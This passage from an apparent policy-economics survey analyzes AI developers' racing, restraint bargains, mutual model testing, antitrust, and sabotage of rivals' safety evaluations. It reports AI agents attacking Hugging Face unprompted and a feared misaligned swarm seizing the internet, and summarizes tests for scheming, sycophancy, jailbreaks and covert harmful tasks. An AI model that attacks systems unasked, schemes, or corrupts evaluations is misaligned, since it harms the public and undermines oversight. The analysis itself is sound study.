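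These results assume that firms see each other's moves immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also study delayed detection, hidden models and distrust, all of which can make restraint harder.

### Firms that see little risk, or disagree about it

Both papers predict that firms will keep developing AI when the hazard is low, and a firm may believe that it is low. The lower cutoff in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* equals the extra profit growth that firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If racing together adds 20 percentage points a year to profit growth, firms must fear a disaster at a rate of roughly 20% a year before they will pace together. This condition is hard to meet in a young industry that expects to grow very quickly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while claiming a potential market of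 $30 trillion.

Some leaders of these companies do express a lot of fear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) points to a summer 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But AI companies might survive that disaster, and in the model, firms have a reason to pace only if a disaster would end both firms' profits.

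Amodei also expects more from a slowdown than the model allows, because he thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) could greatly reduce the danger. In the model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If pacing freed researchers to work on safety, g would rise and both cutoffs would fall. But Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the AI systems of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about these risks from them. If safety research depends on studying capable systems, a slowdown could slow that research too, and pacing would be worth less than it is in the model.

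Disagreement about the risk is a harder problem, since both papers assume the same hazard for both firms. Suppose one firm puts the hazard at 0.9 and its rival puts it at 0.3. The rival values racing together at 0.435 and pacing together at 0.400, so the threat of a race doesn't deter it. It will race whatever the more worried firm does, and at a hazard of 0.9 that firm's best response is to race as well. As in Polborn's model, the developer more eager to press on determines how fast both go.

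Evidence could bring the two estimates together. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, under some conditions, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting if it comes to believe a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, but cutting its supply of chips doesn't have the same effect. The column therefore criticises Amodei for devoting three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

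People can see the same incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and still draw different conclusions from it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Neither reaction suggests that governments will press their companies to take the danger more seriously.

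### Harm to outsiders and a third competitor

The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* are entirely selfish, and a disaster costs them only their future profits. They can still cooperate, so the model is a counterexample to the claim that cooperation depends on companies being public-spirited. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted losses to society.

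The pace that suits the developers may still be far too fast for everyone else. At a hazard of 0.3 they race, and the chance of a disaster is about 26% in the first unit of time and approaches certainty as the race goes on. People who would lose much more than profits would want developers to hold back at a far lower hazard. Making companies pay for the harm they cause could narrow this difference, but only for accidents after which someone is still able to pay.

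An agreement between competitors can hurt outsiders in another way. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposed letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules under an exemption from competition law. The model can't be used to assess his objection because it leaves out customers who would wait longer for better products and smaller companies that might have to follow standards written by their larger rivals.

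In theory, the number of companies matters less than one might expect. Fudenberg and Koh say that the upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* also applies to more than two firms. The first firm to stop knows that all the others will see it stop, the next knows the same about those that remain, and so on until the last firm prefers to stop. A small company far behind the frontier adds no risk in either model, but it may once it catches up. The argument requires every firm to see every stop and to expect the others to behave rationally, and it can fail if a single firm thinks the danger is imaginary.

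### What the companies say they want

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later but did not promise to do so. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures, including senior executives, and Fudenberg and Koh count 1,386 by September. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to a headline from The Information listed by The AI Daily Brief, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

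Support varied by company. The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Google and Meta are much larger than Anthropic, so these figures are weak evidence of what most of their staff think.

Amodei's September essay went further than the statement. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination between governments worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and said that although safety measures are expensive, pacing would be "well worth this cost". Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither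 Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan.

A company that intends to race has as much reason to praise restraint as one that intends to hold back, because in every row of the table, a company that races does better if its rival holds back.

A company reveals more when it asks for a rule that would bind itself as well as its rivals. At a hazard of 0.3, a firm would be worse off under a speed limit for everyone than in a race, so it shouldn't want the limit. Asking for one suggests that the company puts the hazard above the lower cutoff, unless it expects the rule to fail or to hurt its rivals more. Karpf raises the suspicion that rivals would be hurt more when he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one.

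The suspicion depends on what kind of slowdown Amodei wants. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits on the threshold while its rival catches up, and so loses its advantage. Amodei expects coordinated pacing to give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead. That sounds more like everyone slowing down in proportion, which would preserve the current order and give a company in second place less reason to agree.

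Public statements can still help if the hazard is between the two cutoffs, where both racing and pacing are equilibria and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that nobody was willing to stop alone. Connor Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. These remarks fit a hazard between the cutoffs better than one above them, where a company with a clear lead would slow down on its own.

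Anthropic did slow down slightly on its own later in the year. In November, Amodei called for legal speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and described the company's first steps. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised that, for the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on improving future models' capabilities. Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and Amodei himself wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

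He also called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi wants him to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he would, only his rivals stand in the way. Otherwise, he prefers some development to none even with everyone's cooperation.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the six-week delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining starts. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. It is better evidence than a speech because it may have reduced Anthropic's lead. Still, a company might accept a delay this short for security reasons alone, whatever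 it expected its rivals to do.

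## The view that rivals can trade knowledge for restraint

Anthropic delayed its training run without getting anything from its rivals in return. A leading developer could instead offer a rival knowledge in exchange for restraint, as Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest in *The IAEA Solution*. The leader in a technology race would share some of its discoveries, and the laggard would give up the dangerous line of research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes and checks that they don't use it to build weapons. The paper is a preliminary draft about states, but most of its reasoning applies to any two competitors when one is ahead of the other.

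### The terms of the bargain

Each player has a stock of AI knowledge, and the leader starts G units ahead. In every period, each player chooses whether to do research, at a cost of 1. Research yields a new unit of knowledge with probability ν and causes an accident with probability φ. Each accident costs both players λ. Any discovery that advances the frontier has a probability θ of producing *transformative AI*, a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gets τ in every later period and the loser pays κ. Neither player knows how far away the breakthrough is.

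Each unit of ordinary knowledge is also worth α per period to the leader while only the leader has it, and α/2 per period to each player once both have it. The leader can share any amount of its lead, and the laggard can use what it receives without risking an accident because the leader has already made the mistakes.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit of knowledge, so the gap stays at G. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, both act from then on as they would without a bargain, which usually means racing. If both keep the bargain, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard's knowledge grows without any research of its own. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader is experimenting.

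### Why the gap matters

Stafford and Trager find that a race is easiest to avoid when the laggard is far behind, but only if ordinary knowledge isn't too valuable. They call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If ordinary knowledge is too valuable, the laggard does research however far behind it is, and a leader with nothing to fear from the laggard may refuse to share knowledge. In that case they find a Goldilocks effect, in which the bargain holds only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

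In the main example, δ = 0.95, ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4. Each player that does research causes both players an expected accident loss (λφ) of 0.25 per period. Solving the game with these numbers gives the present values below, which exclude the players' existing knowledge.

| Gap | Laggard keeps the bargain | Laggard races | Leader's gain from withholding a unit | Leader's loss from the race that follows |
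| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 11.7 |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 8.6 | 9.3 |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Very large | −2.4 | −12.7 | 8.6 | 6.4 |

The leader and the laggard both keep the bargain only at a gap of 2. At a gap of 1, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. At 3 or more, the leader gains more by keeping a discovery to itself than it loses in the race. Some other parameter values allow a wider range of gaps.

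The leader gains 8.6 from withholding because a unit it keeps to itself earns an extra 0.45 in every future period. Against a very distant laggard, it loses only 6.4 from the race, through the laggard's accidents and discoveries. If the expected loss from accidents were above about 0.45 instead of 0.25, that alone would make the leader share with a laggard however far behind. If α were below about 0.33, a very distant laggard would stop doing research without any bargain.

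Higher stakes can make this bargain easier, even though a bigger prize usually makes racing more tempting. A leader will share knowledge in exchange for a rival's restraint only if it fears losing the race. If losing lowers the loser's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, a race reduces the leader's payoff by only 7.4 even at a gap of 1, so the leader withholds its knowledge at every gap.

Stafford and Trager don't work out how real developers would measure a "unit" of knowledge. They suggest the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. Both would be hard for companies that treat small technical improvements as trade secrets, and a laggard would want to know that the leader hadn't left out anything important.

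### Why cash payments can fail

A leader could pay the laggard to stop racing. If it pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep going, unless a court or government can enforce the contract.

Regular payments have a different weakness. The laggard does no research and receives no knowledge, so the gap grows and the leader has less and less to fear from a race. Eventually the laggard may be so far behind that it wouldn't race even if the payments stopped, so the leader would stop paying. A laggard that expects this starts racing before the gap gets that large, and a leader that expects the laggard to quit the deal stops paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so the two never make the deal.

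Sharing knowledge avoids this because the laggard keeps up with the leader. The laggard can rejoin the race at any time with the same chance of winning as before, so the leader still has the same reason to share.

Stafford and Trager find cases where only cash payments work and others where both cash and sharing knowledge work. Cash payments break down when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off, because the laggard can then predict roughly when the leader will stop paying. If discoveries are rare, even a leader one discovery away from stopping may keep paying for a long time, and the laggard may be content to wait.

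### What happens when one side can't see

Stafford and Trager examine two versions of the bargain in which one player can't observe whether the other is complying.

In the first, the laggard can do research in secret. It can't make much use of its secret discoveries without revealing them, so it earns nothing extra from them until it races openly. If its research causes an accident, the leader infers that the laggard cheated and ends the bargain. While the bargain lasts, the laggard keeps receiving the leader's knowledge, so it never falls further behind than it was at the start.

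For some parameter values, this is an attractive way to cheat, so the leader expects cheating and refuses to share at all. The bargain still works if transformative AI is probably many periods away, or if accidents are likely or severe, because the laggard would then pay for years of research, and risk accidents that hurt it as well, for a small chance of winning.

The risk that an accident will expose secret research may be a weak deterrent for AI companies, because research inside a company can go wrong without outsiders noticing. Stafford and Trager find that the laggard sometimes complies even if secret research could never cause an accident, because complying saves the cost of the research. But a company that already spends heavily to catch up with a leader evidently thinks the chance of winning is worth that cost.

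In the second version, the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so it can't demand a unit for each one. Instead, the leader owes it one unit every K periods, and the bargain ends if the leader misses a delivery.

Bad luck can end the bargain even when nobody cheats. A leader that makes a discovery in 40% of periods and owes one unit of knowledge every three periods will discover nothing in about 22% of those intervals. It can then share part of its existing lead, but after enough bad luck it has no lead left to share. The laggard can't tell an unlucky leader from a dishonest one, so the bargain collapses. Stafford and Trager still find values for which both players accept this risk, usually when discoveries are moderately frequent, moderately valuable, and individually unlikely to produce transformative AI.

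These results show that a bargain can survive even if one player can't monitor the other. They don't cover cases where neither can monitor the other, which are closer to that of two secretive companies. Stafford and Trager also expect large-scale cheating to show up in hiring and purchases of resources. These signs would help a leader more if the laggard had promised to do no research at all than if it had agreed to give up one line of research and kept the same staff and computers for everything else.

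They also dispute how far Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information applies. They argue that information makes a race more dangerous in that earlier model because each team knows exactly what it must do to beat the others. But nobody yet knows exactly what would produce transformative AI.

### The nuclear precedent

In 1963, President Kennedy warned of a large increase in the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Around 40 countries could now build them, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager partly credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

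The United States and the Soviet Union's first draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the weapons objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and several of the objectors were thought capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the text in 1967. Article IV of the final treaty commits its members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information for peaceful uses, and Article III requires inspections that don't hamper civilian development.

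Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in this history. Some countries were close enough to a bomb for the superpowers to make concessions, but most weren't so close that they would refuse to give up pursuing one in exchange for civilian help.

The historian Dane Swango rejects this reading. He argues that when the United States signed the treaty, it was not committed to helping the countries that renounced nuclear weapons and was willing to share technology with some that stayed outside it. Stafford and Trager reply that, whatever the United States intended, the promise of help was essential in persuading other countries to join. They cite Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found that after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers made membership of non-proliferation agreements a condition of assistance, and that the prospect of assistance persuaded some countries to join.

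A more serious objection is that civilian assistance spread knowledge countries could use to make weapons. Stafford and Trager cite studies by Matthew Kroenig, Matthew Fuhrmann and others suggesting that countries receiving nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue the bomb and eventually get it. Fuhrmann also found that countries in the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. These findings are compatible, because assistance can make weapons easier to build while membership makes countries less willing to build them.

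In the model, shared knowledge could help a laggard break its promise, but the laggard's threat to resume racing also gives the leader a reason to keep its own. If the knowledge were useless for racing, the laggard would gradually lose that threat, and the bargain would have the same weakness as cash payments. A leader that shared only harmless discoveries to avoid proliferation would therefore weaken the bargain.

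Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had advantages that AI companies lack. International inspectors checked whether countries were complying, and some countries got security guarantees from a nuclear power. Nuclear weapons also already existed, so everybody knew what the countries without them were giving up, whereas an AI company would have to give up a line of research whose results nobody can yet describe.

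### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the best-documented exchange between leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models in June and early July 2025. They published the results on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's application programming interface (API), through which outside developers send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models because they would have blocked many of the tests. Neither gave the other access to unreleased models.

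Bowman and colleagues mainly looked for harmful tendencies. An AI agent based on Claude created thousands of simulated conversations, and a Claude model then scored the behaviour in them. None of the models was egregiously misaligned. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse. They gave detailed help with drug recipes and improvised bombs, often after a simple, direct request. Every model except o3 showed some degree of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and in extreme cases models encouraged delusional beliefs.

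Anthropic wrote in its summary that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models overall. But in a passage that VentureBeat quotes, Anthropic said that o4-mini, like GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, often looked somewhat more concerning than either Claude model.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when users tried to override them. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer as many as 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made more things up. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming.

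The results also show that a rival's test can be inaccurate without any sabotage. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all conversations, and Anthropic said its own setup was almost certainly the cause. Anthropic also lacked access to the models' private reasoning and couldn't test o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, without changing its tools. In a test of whether models could secretly carry out a harmful task, Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to how well each model worked with the software. OpenAI likewise warned against exact comparisons, partly because it had written some of its tests to target weaknesses in its own models.

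### What each side gained and gave away

Anthropic and OpenAI each got a second opinion on their models from people with different ideas about what might go wrong. Anthropic learned about weaknesses in its models and improved its testing tools. OpenAI got outside confirmation that its reasoning models were relatively robust, and had its models tested in unusual scenarios, including some that checked whether they would report wrongdoing without permission.

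Each company also revealed something about its methods, since a company's choice of tests shows which dangers it takes seriously. The public learned about faults that either company might have preferred to describe in its own words. But the models were already on sale, so a determined rival could have found many of the same faults with an ordinary account. The companies also exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings, so each could object to the other's conclusions.

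This was a much smaller trade than the one Stafford and Trager describe. Neither company gave up any research or handed over the knowledge needed to build a stronger model. The trade might still make restraint easier by helping rivals agree about how dangerous their models are. But each company would have to trust the other's tests, even though a tester could corrupt the results.

Access also creates a risk of copying. According to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. The Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini still hoped joint testing would become regular. Bowman and colleagues expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's evaluations, because it takes a lot of organising and outsiders don't know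 the models well. They thought publishing tests for everyone to use might scale better.

### The 2026 agreement

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic came close to agreeing on a more formal exchange. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September that the two had discussed it before that summer's security incidents. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes a legally binding agreement under which each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the data it obtained.

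Accounts differ on what happened next. Mint described the talks as continuing, as did Rai (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. But Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a summary from The AI Daily Brief in which the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The word "neared" in The Information's headline fits an abandoned deal better, but it doesn't settle the matter.

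Ehsan's explanations for the failure are guesses, but they describe real disadvantages of letting a rival test a model. The rival learns where the model breaks and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. The promise not to keep data would have addressed the distillation problem if each side could check that the other had honored the promise.

A warning from a rival could also become evidence in court. Elon Musk, who suggested a similar proposal, said liability would be "enormous" if a company released a model after a competitor had warned about it. This might make companies more careful about releases, but also more reluctant to let others test their models. A rule requiring every developer to accept testing would at least remove the advantage of refusing.

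In September, OpenAI's policy chief Chris Lehane said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He didn't describe any exchange of models or test results. By November, OpenAI had agreements with four outside evaluators, named in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. However, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found that developers still did much of the testing in-house.

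### Antitrust law as a cost of trading

Competitors that cooperate also risk breaking antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks most safety collaborations might survive a challenge, but that fear of investigation can stop companies from attempting them.

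The antitrust risk depends on what the companies trade. Sharing test methods or accident reports resembles ordinary research cooperation. A joint pause is riskier, because a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output, which is a classic antitrust offence. The exchange that Stafford and Trager propose combines the two, since one competitor gives another knowledge on condition that the recipient stops competing in some line of research.

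OpenAI's charter similarly promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Here the laggard offers to help the leader instead of receiving help. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own but would probably need the other project's consent to assist it, and that a court might treat the arrangement as an illegal agreement.

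The legal risk lowers the payoff from restraint. If restraint in the earlier assurance game requires an agreement with an expected legal cost of 0.5 to each developer, each must think its rival is at least two-thirds likely to hold back, up from one-half, for restraint to be as good as racing. At a cost of 1, restraint is no better than racing even if the rival is certain to hold back.

Uncertainty increased in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead suggests that the companies may have limited the 2025 exercise to public models because they feared regulators, but neither company's report gives this as a reason. Concern about trade secrets would also explain the choice.

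Companies already have some protection from antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act subjects qualifying joint research to the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss, rather than the triple damages plaintiffs can normally claim. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it could help with joint testing but not with a pause. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific proposal before they carry it out. Felstead wants Congress to allow narrow, temporary pauses in response to specific dangers, and to create an antitrust exemption for sharing safety information like the existing one for cybersecurity threats.

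Sam Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, the Los Angeles Times reported. Lehane also said the three companies needed no waiver to coordinate on safety. These statements weaken the excuse that the law prevents all cooperation. They are plausible for shared tests and incident reports, but much less reassuring about agreed limits on the speed of development, for which Amodei wants the government's help.

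A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Claims Journal, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that it had become part of an annual defence bill, but said any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of the year. As reported, the exemption would cover sharing information, but any restraint that companies promised in return would still be subject to ordinary law.

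## The view that a developer gains by degrading its rival's safety evaluations

A company that lets a competitor test its models has to trust the competitor to test them honestly, and the competitor may have reasons not to. When two developers compete for the same prize, either can improve its chances by getting better or by making the other worse. A rival's safety evaluations are a tempting target because the rival uses them to help decide when to release its models.

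Economists have studied this temptation since the 1980s, mostly in offices and sports.

### Why relative prizes reward harm

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, asked why managers often keep salaries close together, even though this may disappoint their best workers. He argued that when pay depends on how workers compare with each other, a worker can get ahead by hindering colleagues as well as by working harder. A smaller pay gap gives workers less reason to hinder each other.

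Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, give the general condition. A contestant adds sabotage until the cost of a little more equals its expected benefit. That benefit is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the gap between the winner's and the loser's prizes. The cost includes effort, concealment and expected punishment. Suppose winning is worth 100 more than losing, and one act of sabotage costs 4 and raises the chance of winning by five percentage points. The expected benefit is 5, so the contestant gains from the act. If the gap shrinks to 60, the expected benefit falls to 3, which is less than the cost.

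Experiments mostly find that people sabotage more when the gap between prizes is wider. After Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two points to three, teams committed more fouls. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) cites a survey in which Australian workers were less willing to help each other when promotion was worth more. It also describes Amegashie's own model, in which productive effort rises with the prize up to a point, after which a bigger prize increases only sabotage.

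If the first company to build a very powerful AI takes nearly everything, the gap between the prizes for winning and losing is enormous. Tan proposed sharing the prize to discourage racing, but sharing would also discourage sabotage by narrowing this gap. The evidence that larger gaps encourage sabotage comes mainly from laboratory experiments and sports, because sabotage elsewhere rarely leaves records for economists to study. Nobody has measured how AI companies respond to the same incentives.

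### Why more rivals weaken the motive

A developer that improves its own model gains on every rival. If it instead damages one rival's model, all the other rivals also benefit, although only the saboteur spends resources on it. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, therefore calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon, meaning that it is more likely when there are few competitors.

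Suppose developers start with equal strength and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total. The table compares a developer halving one rival's strength with raising its own by half.

| Developers | Chance at the start | After halving one rival's strength | After raising own strength by half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 60% |
| 3 | 33% | 40% | 43% |
| 5 | 20% | 22% | 27% |

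If the two actions cost the same, sabotage is the better choice with two developers, and self-improvement is better with three or more.

Counting companies can be misleading, though. Suppose that two of five developers are each ten times as strong as each of the other three. Each of the two leaders has a 43% chance of winning. If one leader halves the other's strength, its own chance rises to 56%, compared with 54% if it increases its own strength by half. A market with several small competitors may therefore offer little protection against sabotage if two companies are far ahead.

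The dilution also disappears if one act of sabotage hurts every rival. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment by Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch in which sabotage reduced the output of all opponents, and the number of contestants did not affect how much people sabotaged. Tampering with a safety test that many developers share would be sabotage of this kind. The published tests that Bowman and colleagues suggested would be easier for outsiders to inspect, but corrupting one would also harm more rivals.

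### Which rivals are the likely targets

Saboteurs usually go after the strongest contestant. In judo world championships, lower-ranked fighters used obstructive tactics more, and higher-ranked fighters faced more of them. Strong contestants who expect this may hold back early or stay out of the contest.

Liu, Lu and colleagues find in *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect* that two players can sabotage each other more when they are nearly equal in productivity, and that the more productive player is not necessarily attacked more. In British horse racing, jockeys interfere with each other more often in handicap races, where the better horses carry extra weight to make the contest more even.

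In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader lets its rival catch up. Evidence from contests suggests that each developer has more to gain from sabotage when the two are close than when one is far ahead, which is a problem for this equilibrium.

Disclosing progress creates a similar conflict. In experiments by Oliver Gürtler and colleagues, contestants worked harder in the early rounds when the organiser concealed who was leading, because nobody could single out the leader for sabotage later. But rivals that want to coordinate their pace of development need to know the capabilities of each other's models. A developer that discloses its progress to reassure them also shows them whether it is worth sabotaging.

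Disclosing who committed sabotage can discourage it. Amegashie reports an experiment by Harbring and colleagues in which people sabotaged less when their victims would learn who had done it and could retaliate. However, Chowdhury and Gürtler cite an experiment by Friedel Bolle and colleagues suggesting that if people can also avenge retaliation, the damage may escalate into the worst possible outcome for everyone.

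An insider could also degrade a developer's safety evaluations. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (Baik and Lee, 2025) models two groups in which some members would be harmed if their own group won. In one type of equilibrium, the only active member of each group is the one who most wants that group to lose. An employee who thinks the company's success would be dangerous has a similar motive, and could make a test result look worse than it should.

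### When competitors rate each other

A developer invited to test a rival's model can degrade the safety evaluation just by reporting a false result, without having to break into anything.

Jeffrey Carpenter and colleagues studied the temptation to sabotage rivals in an experiment in which people did clerical work and privately rated the quantity and quality of each other's output. They could mark a competitor down without losing anything themselves, and many did. People who expected unfair ratings worked less.

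Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, found similar behaviour outside the laboratory. They analysed ten years of data from Threadless, a website where people submit designs and rate other people's, including more than 38 million ratings of some 150,000 submissions. People often rated designs in weeks when they had none of their own in the contest, so the researchers could compare how the same people rated with and without a prize at stake. A change in the rating rules and a change in the prizes helped rule out other explanations.

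Less skilled designers tended to give their own work high ratings and didn't sabotage others. As designers became more skilled, they increasingly marked down their closest competitors but were lenient towards people who posed no threat to them.

In safety testing, marking a rival down would be false-alarm sabotage. Leniency is also a problem, because a tester that goes easy on a weak competitor may pass a dangerous model without meaning to harm anyone.

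Threadless ratings were anonymous, but when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each showed its findings to the other and then published them under its own name. A company that invented a fault would have risked its reputation, because the other could have tried to reproduce the fault. Falsely reporting a pass would have been safer, because a company has little reason to challenge a good result for its own model.

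### A game of sharing and sabotage

There seems to be no published model in which AI developers sabotage each other's safety evaluations. The closest work has a different saboteur or a different target. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) sketches a game in which an evaluator decides whether to deploy an AI system that may be misaligned. The system can gain only if it is deployed, so the threat to the test comes from the system itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses sabotage between states, but the target is the rival's AI development. Fudenberg and Koh mention sabotage only in their review of other work, as a threat to a rival's data centres. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a 1992 paper by William Baumol in which one firm sabotages another's research and development, though not its safety tests.

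The game below is therefore an illustration with invented numbers. Two developers meet in a series of rounds. In each round, a developer can share safety findings, in which case it loses c = 1 and its partner gains b = 3. It can also sabotage the partner's evaluations, in which case it gains g = 4 and its partner loses h = 3. Sabotage also makes each of them lose ℓ = 1, because a corrupted evaluation raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt both.

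| What the developers do | Payoff in the round |
| --- | --- |
| Both share, neither sabotages | 2 each |
| Neither shares or sabotages | 0 each |
| One shares, the other only sabotages | −5 to the sharer, 6 to the saboteur |
| Both sabotage, neither shares | −1 each |

If there is only one round and no penalty, sabotage adds g − ℓ = 3 to a developer's payoff whatever its rival does. Sharing lowers the sharer's payoff by 1. Both developers therefore sabotage and neither shares, which leaves each with a payoff of −1.

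A penalty can change this. Let q be the chance that the saboteur is caught and F the penalty, which might include damages, prosecution and lost customers. Sabotage pays only if

g > ℓ + qF.

If the penalty F is 10, a 0.3 probability of being caught (q) removes the expected gain from sabotage. If F is below 3, even certain detection won't deter it. The penalty also depends on the victim tracing the sabotage to the developer responsible. If the victim notices half of all sabotage and traces half of what it notices, q is 0.25, and a penalty of 10 isn't enough.

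Judo offers some evidence that penalties deter obstruction. After a 2009 rule change let each fighter commit one obstructive act without a penalty, fighters committed more of them.

### When repetition can sustain sharing

Now suppose there is no penalty (F = 0) but the developers interact repeatedly. Both share and refrain from sabotage until an alarm visible to both goes off. They then stop sharing and sabotage each other in every later round. This threat is credible because, without a penalty, each developer gains from sabotage in any single round.

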